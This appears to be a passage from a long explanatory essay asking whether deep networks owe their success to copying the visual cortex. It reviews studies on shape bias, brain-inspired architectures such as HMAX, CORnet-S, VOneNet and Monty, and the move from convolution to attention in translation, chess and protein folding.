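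The networks also differ from the brain in how they process images. In people, higher visual areas respond to an object's identity more consistently across changes in position and size than lower areas do. *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* reports the opposite trend in 14 convolutional networks, where this consistency fell from the lower layers to the higher ones. The study suggests that the networks may simply learn to attach the same label to many different views of an object. If so, they solve the problem that pooling was meant to solve, but in a different way from the cortex.

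### Texture, shape and human errors

Networks can also be compared with people by their mistakes, which requires no brain recordings. Two systems that work differently can be equally accurate, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks relied on texture, which people mostly ignore. They used a program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and had people and networks classify each image into one of 16 categories.

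When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96 per cent of the time. The figure was about 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and about 43 per cent for AlexNet. These results were hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks recognise objects as the ventral stream does, by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

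The texture bias came largely from training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer revealed what an object was. After training on these pictures, the same ResNet-50 chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time. In 2020 Katherine Hermann and colleagues found that data augmentation also had a large effect. Random crops, which often leave only part of an object in view, made the networks rely more on texture, while blurring and colour changes made them rely more on shape.

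Scale also made networks choose shape more often. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, pretrained on about 4 billion images, chose the shape up to 87 per cent of the time. This is much closer to the human rate than early convolutional networks came, although the transformer's design is based less on the cortex.

In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues re-examined the original test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They pointed out that images with conflicting shape and texture cues measure which cue a network prefers rather than how much it depends on each. They instead removed shape, texture or colour from photographs and measured how far accuracy fell. They concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, the outlines of small parts, and that more modern training and designs reduce this dependence.

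Another 2025 study, by Fenil Doshi and colleagues, used pairs of images made from the same small pieces in different arrangements, so that one might show a wolf and the other an elephant. Only a system that takes in the whole arrangement can name both. Of the 86 models tested, the best were mainly large transformers trained without labels or with text. Using the outlines of small parts is different from recognising the whole. The re-examinations therefore correct the claim about texture, but they don't restore the resemblance between the early convolutional networks and human vision.

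The category that a system prefers in an artificial conflict is only one kind of evidence. Geirhos and colleagues also introduced a measure, called error consistency, of whether two systems fail on the same images. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their accuracies. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on a share of images equal to

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The measure compares this with the observed share, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

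$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If two systems are each right 80 per cent of the time, chance would make them agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 68 per cent of images. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.5. In the 2020 experiments, people tended to fail on the same images as other people, and convolutional networks on the same images as other convolutional networks. Agreement between people and networks was only a little above chance.

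A 2021 follow-up found that networks trained on far more images made errors more like people's, though a clear gap remained. This fits what Gokce and Schrimpf found about human choices. It favours the scaling explanation over the copying explanation, because the networks moved closer to human behaviour mostly as a result of their training.

### An argument about prediction

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the fullest case against these comparisons in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2023). They argued that scoring well on a set of photographs doesn't test any particular hypothesis about how vision works, because many properties go together in ordinary photographs. Things shaped like cats usually have fur, so a network that recognises fur could predict the responses of neurons that respond to a cat's shape. They wanted experiments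 that change one property at a time, as psychologists have long done, and wrote that networks with good scores explain almost none of the results of such experiments.

James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and colleagues replied that a theory of vision has to work on actual images. A psychological account that explains one experiment but can't process a photograph leaves most of vision unexplained. They favoured adding the psychologists' experiments to a shared set of tests to see which model did best overall. In another reply, Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and others described neural networks as a language for stating many hypotheses. If one network fails a test, researchers can change its design, task or training images and try again.

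The replies give good reasons to keep using neural networks in neuroscience. A flawed model that predicts half of the explainable variance in IT is more useful than no model, and critics have not offered a better one that works on photographs. But the criticism is damaging to the copying explanation, which is the stronger claim that a particular resemblance caused a particular success. The results from artificial images and conflicting cues show the problem that Bowers and colleagues described, since networks that seem similar on ordinary photographs can differ a great deal once properties that usually occur together are separated. And if neural networks are a language that can express many hypotheses, the success of one network does not confirm the hypothesis that it copied the cortex.

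### Copying or convergence

Two systems can also become alike because they face the same problem. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor had no such eye. Each lineage evolved it separately, because the number of good ways to form an image is limited. Brains and networks might resemble each other for a similar reason, since both must recognise objects in scenes with the same edges, surfaces and shadows.

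Chen and Bonner (2025) tested this idea in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They broke down the activity of many networks into hundreds of thousands of dimensions, which are independent ways in which the response can vary from image to image. The networks differed in design, task and training data. For each dimension, they measured how far other networks had learned it too and compared it with functional MRI from people. The dimensions that different networks shared were the most brain-like. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

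Chen and Bonner found that the most brain-like dimensions are shared with networks that did not copy the visual cortex. If the match with the brain came mainly from copying, we would expect those dimensions to be peculiar to the networks that did copy it. Together with the equal scores of convolutional networks and transformers, this finding makes convergence the better explanation for most of the match in trained networks.

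The test is imperfect, partly because most vision networks learn from photographs people took of things that interest them, so some of the agreement may come from shared habits of photography. Vision transformers are also not fully independent of the convolutional design, because they still cut images into local patches and apply the same weights to each. A trained, plain fully connected network would be a stricter test. Copying could still explain some of the agreement, since results from untrained networks suggest that local filters give a network a head start towards brain-like activity. But local filters also suit the structure of images, so even that head start might be a case of convergence.

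There is less support for the further claim that the resemblance makes the networks accurate. Yamins and colleagues came close to testing this directly in their 2014 experiment, when they ran one search for networks that were accurate and another for networks that predicted IT. The most accurate networks predicted IT as well as those chosen to predict it, but the networks chosen to predict IT were less accurate.

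Later work further weakened the link between a network's accuracy and its resemblance to the visual cortex. Kazemian's untrained networks resembled it almost as closely as AlexNet did but were poor at recognising scenes. As the networks that Linsley and colleagues studied became more accurate, their match to IT declined.

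## Attempts to copy the brain more closely

If convolutional networks recognise images accurately because they resemble the visual cortex, networks that resemble it more closely should be more accurate. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s by adding loops, noise, brain-like learning rules and a complete wiring diagram. The closer copies often predict the activity of neurons better, and some resist tampering or learn from fewer examples. But they have rarely recognised ordinary photographs more accurately than the standard networks of their day.

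### HMAX

Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published HMAX in 1999 as a model of the ventral stream. By 2007 Thomas Serre, Poggio and others had turned it into a working recognition system. Like the neocognitron, it alternates simple and complex units, but its builders also matched receptive-field sizes and tolerance to position to recordings from the brain. Above the first stage, a simple unit compares its patch of input $x$ with a stored template $t$, and a complex unit takes the largest response among simple units with the same template at nearby positions and sizes:

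$$s=\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\lVert x-t\rVert^2\big),\qquad c=\max_i s_i$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how exact the match must be. HMAX took its templates from images without using labels, and only a classifier at the top learned from object labels.

*A Neuromorphic Approach to Computer Vision*, by HMAX's developers, reports that the model reached an accuracy of about 55 per cent on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories. This put it level with some of the best systems of the time. On a rapid test of whether photographs contained an animal, people and the model were both right about 90 per cent of the time for the least cluttered pictures, and both did worse as clutter increased. But a related system with more units, fewer layers and less tolerance to changes in position did even better on Caltech-101.

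In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus tested a convolutional network similar to AlexNet on the same collection. When trained on only 30 photographs per category, its accuracy was 46.5 per cent, lower than HMAX's. With pretraining on ImageNet, its accuracy rose to 86.5 per cent. So backpropagation and convolution weren't enough to beat HMAX without a large set of labelled photographs. HMAX could not have used those labels in the same way, because its lower layers couldn't learn from them.

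### Brain-like learning and unshared weights

A defender of copying could blame HMAX's learning rule instead of its circuit, but the rule that overtook it is hard to find in a brain. Backpropagation calculates the error signal $\delta_l$ for layer $l$ from the signal in the layer above:

$$\delta_l=\big(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\big)\odot\sigma'(a_l)$$

Here $W_{l+1}$ holds the forward weights between the two layers, $a_l$ is the input to the units of layer $l$, $\sigma'$ is the slope of their non-linear function and $\odot$ means multiplying unit by unit. The error travels back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Synapses work in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections with identical strengths to do this.

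Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, tested two ways around this. Feedback alignment replaces $W^{\top}$ with fixed random weights. In target propagation, the backward connections learn to undo the forward ones and give each layer a target pattern of activity instead of an error signal. The team also removed weight sharing, which they considered equally implausible. Some of the brain-like methods came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but they failed on ImageNet.

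| Learning rule | Weights | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Shared | 36.1% |
| Backpropagation | Separate at each position | 28.6% |
| Feedback alignment | Separate at each position | 6.9% |
| Target propagation, best version | Separate at each position | 1.7% |

Even the convolutional network's five best guesses were all wrong for 40 per cent of the photographs, compared with 18 per cent for AlexNet, because Bartunov and colleagues had to use small networks to make the versions without weight sharing practical to train. They warned that deeper networks might need more careful tuning, and thought it was too early to rule out target propagation.

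*Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) reported ImageNet results approaching those of backpropagation. The networks' backward connections had the same signs as the forward ones but not the same strengths, whereas backpropagation requires both to match. This removed part of the biological objection to backpropagation, but the networks were convolutional and so still shared weights, which is also biologically implausible.

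Weight sharing itself proved harder to give up. Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, looked for a way that a brain might approximate it. Showing a locally connected network many shifted copies of each picture helped only a little. On CIFAR-10, 16 copies raised its accuracy from 80.9 to 85.0 per cent, against 88.3 for a convolutional network. The team's other method interrupts training with a sleep-like phase, in which sideways connections give a group of $N$ neurons the same input $x$. Each neuron then changes its weights $w_i$ according to

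$$\Delta w_i\propto-\Big(z_i-\frac1N\sum_j z_j\Big)x-\gamma\big(w_i-w_i^{\text{init}}\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's response and $w_i^{\text{init}}$ its weights when the phase began. A neuron that responds more than the group's average weakens its active connections, and one that responds less strengthens them. The last term keeps the group from forgetting what it has learned. If $\gamma$ is small, all the neurons end up with nearly the average of their starting weights.

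| Network trained on ImageNet | Accuracy | Average Brain-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 63.5% | 0.357 |
| Locally connected | 46.7% | 0.349 |
| Locally connected, sharing after every batch of 256 images | 61.7% | 0.396 |
| Locally connected, sharing after every 10 batches | 59.3% | 0.385 |
| Locally connected, sharing after every 100 batches | 54.5% | 0.351 |

Brain-Score tests how well a network predicts recordings from the ventral stream and the choices of people and monkeys. Networks with frequent but approximate weight sharing scored higher than the convolutional network, so in this case the more biologically plausible design fit the brain better. But removing weight sharing, as biology seems to require, lowered accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, and accuracy recovered as the team restored it. The results come from one training run per network. All the networks learned by backpropagation,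 and to save time the team set the weights directly to their average instead of simulating sleep.

Recent work has made local learning more competitive as a model of the brain. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) trained three stages of an AlexNet-like network without passing errors between stages. Each stage learned to respond similarly to neighbouring frames of a short artificial video and differently to different videos, with later stages covering larger regions and longer times. The network predicted the responses of neurons in V1, V2 and V4 better than the same design trained to name objects, and its classifications were more like people's. Yerxa and colleagues chose AlexNet partly because newer designs had barely improved predictions of neural responses, so their result is little evidence about whether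 local learning can match the accuracy of the best networks.

### Loops and a simulated V1

Feedback and sideways connections are the most obvious features of the cortex that standard networks lack. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, built CORnet-S, a convolutional network with four stages that stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT. The last three stages contain loops, so V2 and IT each process their input twice and V4 four times, using the same weights each time.

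CORnet-S had 15 layers, not counting the repetitions, and reached 73.1 per cent on ImageNet, more than any other network with fewer than 50 layers in the comparison. It also had the highest Brain-Score of all, 0.471. PNASNet, a much deeper network, reached 82.9 per cent but ranked only 13th on Brain-Score. When Kubilius and colleagues varied the design, a few steps of recurrence mattered most for both measures, but adding more did not help. Unlike feed-forward networks, which can't make such predictions, CORnet-S also predicted which images took monkey IT longer to resolve, with a correlation of 0.25.

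This is one of the better results for copying, since a feature of the cortex improved accuracy in a compact network. But extra layers can perform the same computation as a loop, as the earlier example showed, and the most accurate networks used depth. CORnet-S also needed connections that skip layers, which its builders took from engineering. They tested hundreds of designs before choosing it. From the versions saved during training, they chose the one with the highest Brain-Score, although accuracy rose to 74.4 per cent after several more passes through the data.

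The clearest gain in robustness came from a more literal copy of V1. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, replaced the first stage of several networks with a fixed model of V1 and trained the rest as usual. They called the results VOneNets. The V1 model has 512 channels, half simple cells and half complex cells. Its filters are striped patches whose angles, stripe widths and sizes follow measurements from primates. To imitate the variability of real neurons, the model adds noise to each output $a$:

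$$y=a+\sqrt{a}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a random number with a variance of one, so the variance of the noise equals the strength of the response.

Dapello and colleagues then tested the networks on ordinary photographs, photographs with common corruptions such as blur or fog, and adversarial attacks. In an adversarial attack, someone who knows the network's weights calculates changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice but are meant to make the network make mistakes.

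| Network | Ordinary photographs | Common corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50 with the V1 model | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-50 trained on attacked images | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy and repainted images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |

The V1 model protected the network against attacks almost as well as special training did, without the same loss of accuracy on other images. It barely helped with corrupted images, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3.9 points.

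Most of the protection depended on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, while accuracy on ordinary and corrupted photographs rose slightly. But adding noise to a normal ResNet-50 produced less than half of the overall gain, so the V1 filters contributed too. The exact filters seemed to matter less, because drawing their properties evenly from the biological range changed the results by about one point or less. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), which used smaller images, concludes instead that the measured distribution of these properties matters for resisting corruptions. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the approach by putting a model of the processing before V1 in front of the network, and also reports better robustness.

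How well a network models V1 does not fully explain its robustness. Across 30 networks, Dapello and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between how well a network explained V1 responses and how well it withstood attacks. But the V1 model explained the recordings about equally well with and without noise, even though its robustness differed greatly.

Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, found an even sharper split between similarity to V1 and accuracy. They gave the early part of a ResNet-50 four features of V1 and the pathway leading to it: receptive fields whose centres and surrounds have opposite effects, local weights that are not shared across positions, inhibition between feature maps, and cortical magnification, which gives the centre of gaze more processing than the edges. Together, these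 raised the V1 score from 0.550 to 0.605, above the previous record of 0.594, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 61.3 to 55.1 per cent. Of the individual features, only inhibition between feature maps improved overall accuracy on corrupted images, by half a percentage point.

Cortical magnification caused most of the loss because the network was always centred on the middle of the picture, while objects in ImageNet are often elsewhere. Averaging the network's predictions over five crops brought accuracy back up to 59.9 per cent. Magnification makes sense in an animal that moves its eyes, so a feature that is useful in the brain can harm a network that lacks the features that go with it.

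### Learning from few examples

Dileep George's company Vicarious moved further from standard deep learning with its recursive cortical network, published in *Science* in 2017. The network models how an object produces an image, then recognises the object by searching for the best explanation of the image. It treats outlines and surfaces separately. Sideways connections keep outlines continuous, and top-down signals help assign edges to objects. George and colleagues drew these ideas from neuroscience.

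Vicarious's network beat deep networks at reading text in photographs, with 300 times less training data. It also solved 66.6 per cent of the distorted-text puzzles that reCAPTCHA used to tell people from programs. Researchers consider such a test broken if a program can solve 1 per cent. Top-down signals probably contributed to the gain in data efficiency, because letters in these puzzles overlap. But letters are defined by their outlines, which suits the network's design unusually well. Vicarious did not show that the network could handle the varied objects and textures of ImageNet.

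The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, is based on a theory of the whole neocortex. According to the theory, each cortical column, a small vertical unit of cortex, learns complete models of objects by combining what it senses with how the sensor moves. In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested the first such program, Monty, on 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty sees only a small patch of an object at a time. It stores each object as a set of 3D points, with the direction and curvature of the surface at each point.

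To recognise an object, Monty keeps a score $e_k$ for every hypothesis $k$ about which object it is sensing, where on the object the sensor is and how the object is turned. After each movement it updates the score:

$$e_k\leftarrow e_k+\Delta_k^{\text{shape}}+\Delta_k^{\text{other}},\qquad \Delta_k^{\text{other}}\ge 0$$

The shape term can be negative, unlike the term for colour and other features, so a surface that slopes the wrong way counts against a hypothesis but the wrong colour never does.

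After learning from 14 views of each object, Monty identified 98.6 per cent of the objects in familiar orientations and 93.0 per cent in random new ones. It still identified 73.1 per cent in new orientations with sensor noise added and every surface changed to the same blue. Leadholm and colleagues contrast this reliance on shape with the texture bias of deep networks, but they built that reliance into Monty through the scoring rule, whereas a convolutional network would have to learn it.

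They also compared Monty with vision transformers trained on the same 14 views, and report that Monty's learning compares favourably in speed, computation and the ability to keep learning without forgetting. They left out data augmentation so that both systems had the same views, which is reasonable but removed the usual way of teaching a transformer to ignore changes that don't matter. Monty also starts with explicit three-dimensional geometry, and in the simulator it can jump straight to the most informative part of an object. These advantages are legitimate for a robot that can move, but they mean the comparison tests built-in geometry and movement as much as resemblance to the cortex.

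Recognising 77 isolated objects is also much easier than sorting photographs into a thousand categories. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) calls Monty a "simple, first-generation implementation". The theory of cortical columns is still a hypothesis, so even a much more successful Monty would not copy a circuit that neuroscientists already understood.

### A wiring diagram and top-down feedback

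The fruit fly provides the strongest case for copying a circuit in detail. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had built a network from the measured connections among 64 types of cell in the fly's motion pathways. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how each cell behaves or how strong each type of connection is. The team trained these missing values, only 734 numbers, by backpropagation until the network could detect motion in film clips. Although the team had not trained the network on any recordings of neurons, the activity of its simulated cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, the model correctly predicted that the cells known as T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion.

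The result shows that a wiring diagram and a task can together predict what individual neurons do. The team wanted to explain the fly's vision rather than build a better motion detector, so the gain was in how well the model matched real neurons. The fly also supports weight sharing better than the cat does, because its eye has hundreds of facets with nearly the same circuit behind each one. The model therefore uses the same weights for every copy of the circuit.

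Nobody has a comparable diagram of the human visual system, but Tugsbayar, Richards and colleagues (2026) copied its broad layout in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*. In their networks, signals from higher areas adjust how strongly lower areas respond to their input, as feedback appears to do in the cortex. The networks had to combine sights and sounds. Those whose feedback followed the layout of the human brain leaned slightly towards vision, as people do, while otherwise identical networks with different feedback behaved differently. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study in August 2026, judged the evidence solid and described "modest but meaningful benefits for learning dynamics and robustness". They thought the evidence only partly supported the broader claim that such layouts predict behaviour in general. The experiment shows that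 feedback changes what a network learns, but it does not show that feedback would help a large network recognise photographs.

### Different gains from different copies

The table separates the kinds of gain. A dash means that the main study did not test for that kind of gain or that it was not the aim.

| Closer copy | Accuracy | Robustness | Data efficiency | Neural fit | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
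| HMAX | Competitive in 2007, later far behind | – | Ahead of an AlexNet-like network without pretraining | Poor for IT | 101 categories |
| Feedback alignment and target propagation | Much lower | – | – | – | ImageNet |
| Unshared weights with a sleep phase | Slightly lower | – | – | Better | ImageNet |
| CORnet-S | Better among shallow networks | – | – | Better | ImageNet |
| VOneNet | Lower | Much better against attacks | – | Better for V1 | ImageNet |
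| Four V1 features in ResNet-50 | Lower | Little change | – | Better for V1 | ImageNet, reduced images |
| Recursive cortical network | Better on text | Better with overlapping letters | Much better | – | Text in photographs |
| Monty | High on 77 objects | Good with noise and new colours | Good | – | Simulated objects |
| Fly network | – | – | – | Strong | Motion in film clips |
| Top-down feedback | – | Modestly better | – | More human-like bias | Small audiovisual task |

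Neural fit improved most often, which is unsurprising because many of the teams chose their designs to improve it. The improvements in data efficiency came from systems with strong built-in assumptions about shape, tested on tasks that depended almost entirely on shape. That fits the structure explanation at least as well as the copying explanation. VOneNet is harder to account for with the other explanations, because its noise and filters came directly from physiology and together provided protection that its designers had not tuned them to provide.

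### Less computing power and less tuning

Defenders of closer copies of the brain can reply that these designs never had the resources of their rivals. CORnet-S trained on two GPUs. Each of Pogoncheff and colleagues' networks trained for about 12 hours on a single GPU, with photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Pogodin and colleagues halved the width of their network so that the version with unshared weights would fit in memory. By contrast, the convolutional network that matched the best vision transformers in 2023 used 110,000 core hours and benefited from years of tuning by other people.

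Tuning can matter as much as design. New training methods alone improved an old ResNet-50 by 2.7 points, more than two-thirds as much as the 3.9 points that VOneNet lost on ordinary photographs. Engineers developed those methods for standard networks, and a network with noise or loops may need different ones. Kubilius and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all the variants of CORnet-S with the same settings, so better settings might have narrowed the differences between them.

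This is a good reason not to dismiss closer copies, but it doesn't support the copying explanation. If deep learning works mainly because of the circuit it copied, a closer copy should have an advantage even with modest computing power and tuning. VOneNet was trained the same way as ResNet-50 but was less accurate. Pogodin and colleagues also trained their networks the same way as each other, and the more biological ones were less accurate. If closer copies would win with enough computing power and tuning, those two things deserve much of the credit.

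A fair test would name the biological feature and the expected gain in advance. It would give each design the same data and computing power, and the same number of attempts at finding good training settings. It would also include a non-biological control of similar complexity, such as a shuffled wiring diagram, to check that any benefit comes from the biology and not just from an extra component. And it would compare the designs at several sizes, by fitting a curve to the error $E$ after training on $N$ images:

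$$E(N)=E_\infty+a\,N^{-b}$$

$E_\infty$ is the error that remains however many images there are. Suppose that a feature reduces $a$ by 10 per cent and that $b$ is 0.35, the value that Bachmann and colleagues found for fully connected networks. The feature is then worth about 35 per cent more images, since $(1/0.9)^{1/0.35}\approx1.35$. Anyone with a larger collection could match that gain. The advantage of a feature that increased $b$ would keep growing with the data, and more data could not erase the advantage of one that lowered $E_\infty$.

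None of these studies meets all the conditions. Dapello and colleagues came closest, with identical training, three base networks and controls for each part of the V1 model, but they did not vary the amount of training data. It is therefore unknown whether the 3.9-point drop that their V1 model caused on ordinary photographs would shrink or grow with a larger training set.

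## Whether the design carries over to abilities other than vision

In 1980, vision was the only ability for which engineers had even a rough template. According to the fourth premise of the copying explanation, other abilities have no understood template, so machines cannot gain them until one is found. But a design drawn from the visual cortex has worked on data unrelated to vision, and its resemblance to a visual circuit cannot explain that success. Machines have also gained abilities such as language without any template, which is stronger evidence against the premise.

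### Speech, Go, proteins and DNA

Speech was the first ability other than vision for which researchers used this design. In 1989, the same year as the zip-code network, Alex Waibel, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published a time-delay network that distinguished the consonants b, d and g in Japanese. They cut each recording into 15 steps of 10 milliseconds and measured the strength of the sound in 16 frequency bands at each step. A unit in the first hidden layer covered three neighbouring steps and all 16 bands. The network used the same weights at every step, because a b sounds much the same wherever it occurs in the recording. It did not share weights across frequencies, because a pattern shifted in frequency may be a different sound. The network identified 98.5 per cent of 1,946 test sounds, compared with 93.7 per cent for the best hidden Markov model, the statistical method then standard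 in speech recognition.

In 2016 DeepMind used convolution to generate speech. A sound wave repeats similar shapes many times a second, which suits shared filters, but WaveNet, DeepMind's program, had to produce 16,000 numbers for every second of sound, and a small filter covers almost none of that. Its designers therefore spread the filters out. Each filter combined two points, and the gap between the points doubled from one layer to the next, so ten layers covered

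$$1+(1+2+4+\dots+512)=1{,}024$$

numbers, or 64 milliseconds. Listeners gave WaveNet's American English an average of 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for the best rival system and 4.55 for recordings of a person.

The board game Go fits convolution even better. Whether a stone survives depends on the points next to it, and the same arrangement of stones has the same effect almost anywhere on the board. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used convolutional networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. The networks did not do this alone, because AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. (A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent.)

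The design also worked for proteins, which look like a much less promising case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in a 2018 contest to predict these shapes, treated the task like reading a picture. Its network took a square table in which the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ held information about amino acids $i$ and $j$, and predicted the distance between them. Proteins contain many coils and folded sheets, which produce similar stripes in different parts of such a table. AlphaFold produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, and the next-best entry did so for 14.

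In DNA, the local pattern is a short sequence of letters that a particular protein binds to, and it can occur at many places in the genome. Biologists already searched for these sequences by sliding a table of scores along the DNA, almost exactly as a convolutional filter does. From 2015, researchers trained convolutional networks to learn the scores from data.

The convolutional design, which has roots in the visual cortex, also worked well on protein folding and DNA. The cortex cannot have supplied a template for these abilities, because the brain has no system for predicting how proteins fold or for reading DNA sequences. The structure explanation easily accounts for the design's success, since all these data have local patterns that recur in different places.

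### Where attention took over

Sentences also contain local, repeated patterns. A phrase such as "in the morning" has much the same function wherever it appears. Two convolutional translation programs, ByteNet and ConvS2S, were among the best available in early 2017. But related words can be far apart. With filters three words wide, it takes 49 layers for information from the first word of a 50-word sentence to reach the last. If the gaps between the positions each filter reads double with every layer, as in WaveNet, it takes six. Attention needs only one layer because it connects every word directly to every other.

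*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and compared it with both programs. The comparison used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match those of human translators. From English to German, even the smaller of its two transformers beat ConvS2S by more than two points with about a third of the computation. From English to French, the smaller one scored 38.1, below ConvS2S, but the larger one scored higher than ConvS2S with about 15 per cent of its computation.

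The same weakness appears in chess, even though the board has only 64 squares. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, played chess with a convolutional network and beat the leading chess program in 2017. But its designers noted that convolution suits chess less well than Go, because a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero's approach in an open program called Leela Chess Zero. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that, in their networks, information about a piece in one corner needed at least seven steps to reach the opposite corner. The networks often missed threats involving distant squares.

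Leela Chess Zero's volunteers began using attention in 2022, according to the project's *2022 Progress!* (2023). Their first full transformer, BT1, matched their best convolutional network, T78, with less than half the weights and computation. By February 2024 a larger transformer, BT4, was 270 Elo points ahead of T78 when both chose moves without search, a lead that should give it a score of about 83 per cent against T78. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) found that a transformer with only 6 million weights led AlphaZero's network by even more.

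| Task and measure | Convolutional network | Its computation | Network with attention | Its computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, BLEU | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ for training | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ for training |
| English to French, BLEU | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ for training | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for training |
| Chess, T78 and BT4, Elo points | 0 (reference) | 12.5 billion per position | +270 | 7.6 billion per position |
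| Chess, AlphaZero's network and a small transformer, Elo rating | 1620 | 1.77 billion per position | 2105 | 0.21 billion per position |

The last row probably makes attention look better than it is, because Monroe and Chalmers trained their network on games that a strong transformer had played, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own games, starting from random play.

There is no such direct comparison for proteins. The second AlphaFold, which won the 2020 contest, replaced the convolutional network with one built around attention, and its median score was 92.4 out of 100. But DeepMind also changed much else, including how the program turned its predictions into a structure, so the improvement can't be credited to attention alone. In genomics, the replacement was only partial. Enformer, a 2021 network that predicts gene activity from DNA, uses convolution to find short patterns and attention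 to relate patterns up to about 100,000 letters apart. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.85 with measurements, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier convolutional network, which could use DNA only up to about 20,000 letters away.

Attention makes fewer assumptions than convolution about which positions matter to each other, so its success seems to support the scaling explanation. But much of the later progress in chess came from building knowledge back in. A bishop, for example, can reach distant squares on its diagonal in one move, so those squares are effectively close to it. Leela's developers added a learned number for each pair of squares to the attention calculation, and the network played as if it were 50 per cent larger. Letting those numbers change with the arrangement of the pieces gave a similar gain. Monroe and Chalmers tested three ways of telling a small network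 where the squares are. The most flexible raised its accuracy at predicting moves from 57.4 to 59.3 per cent, slightly more than they expected from doubling the network's size.

After training, most of the network's attention heads followed the moves of one kind of piece. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that a newer version added over 100 Elo points to Leela and helped it win tournaments against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. They credit a design that matches the structure of chess. The second AlphaFold likewise had a component that reflects the geometric fact that the distances between any three points must form a triangle.

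The transformer also kept weight sharing, which is half of the convolutional idea. It applies the same weights to every word, and Vaswani and colleagues point out that part of each layer is equivalent to a convolution with filters one word wide. In moving from images to language, designers dropped the other half, local receptive fields, which restrict each unit to a small neighbourhood. Hubel and Wiesel had observed local receptive fields in the cortex, but nobody had observed weight sharing there.

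### The origin of the transformer

Vaswani and colleagues gave three engineering reasons for relying on attention. It needs less computation per layer than the alternatives for sentences of ordinary length, the hardware can process all the words of a training sentence at once, and information has a short path between distant words. Uszkoreit (2017), one of the paper's eight authors, added in the announcement, *Transformer*, that the design was a much better fit for modern chips. Attention itself came from earlier translation programs, which used it to find the relevant words in the original sentence while writing each word of the translation.

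The attention operation in transformers takes its name from psychology but has little to do with what psychologists mean by the word. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes several ways transformers differ from brains. In most artificial networks, a layer multiplies its activity by stored weights, which loosely resemble the strengths of synapses. Attention also multiplies one pattern of activity by another, and it is hard to see how neurons would do this. A transformer also has no working memory of its own, so when it writes a sentence, it adds each new word to its input and processes the longer text.

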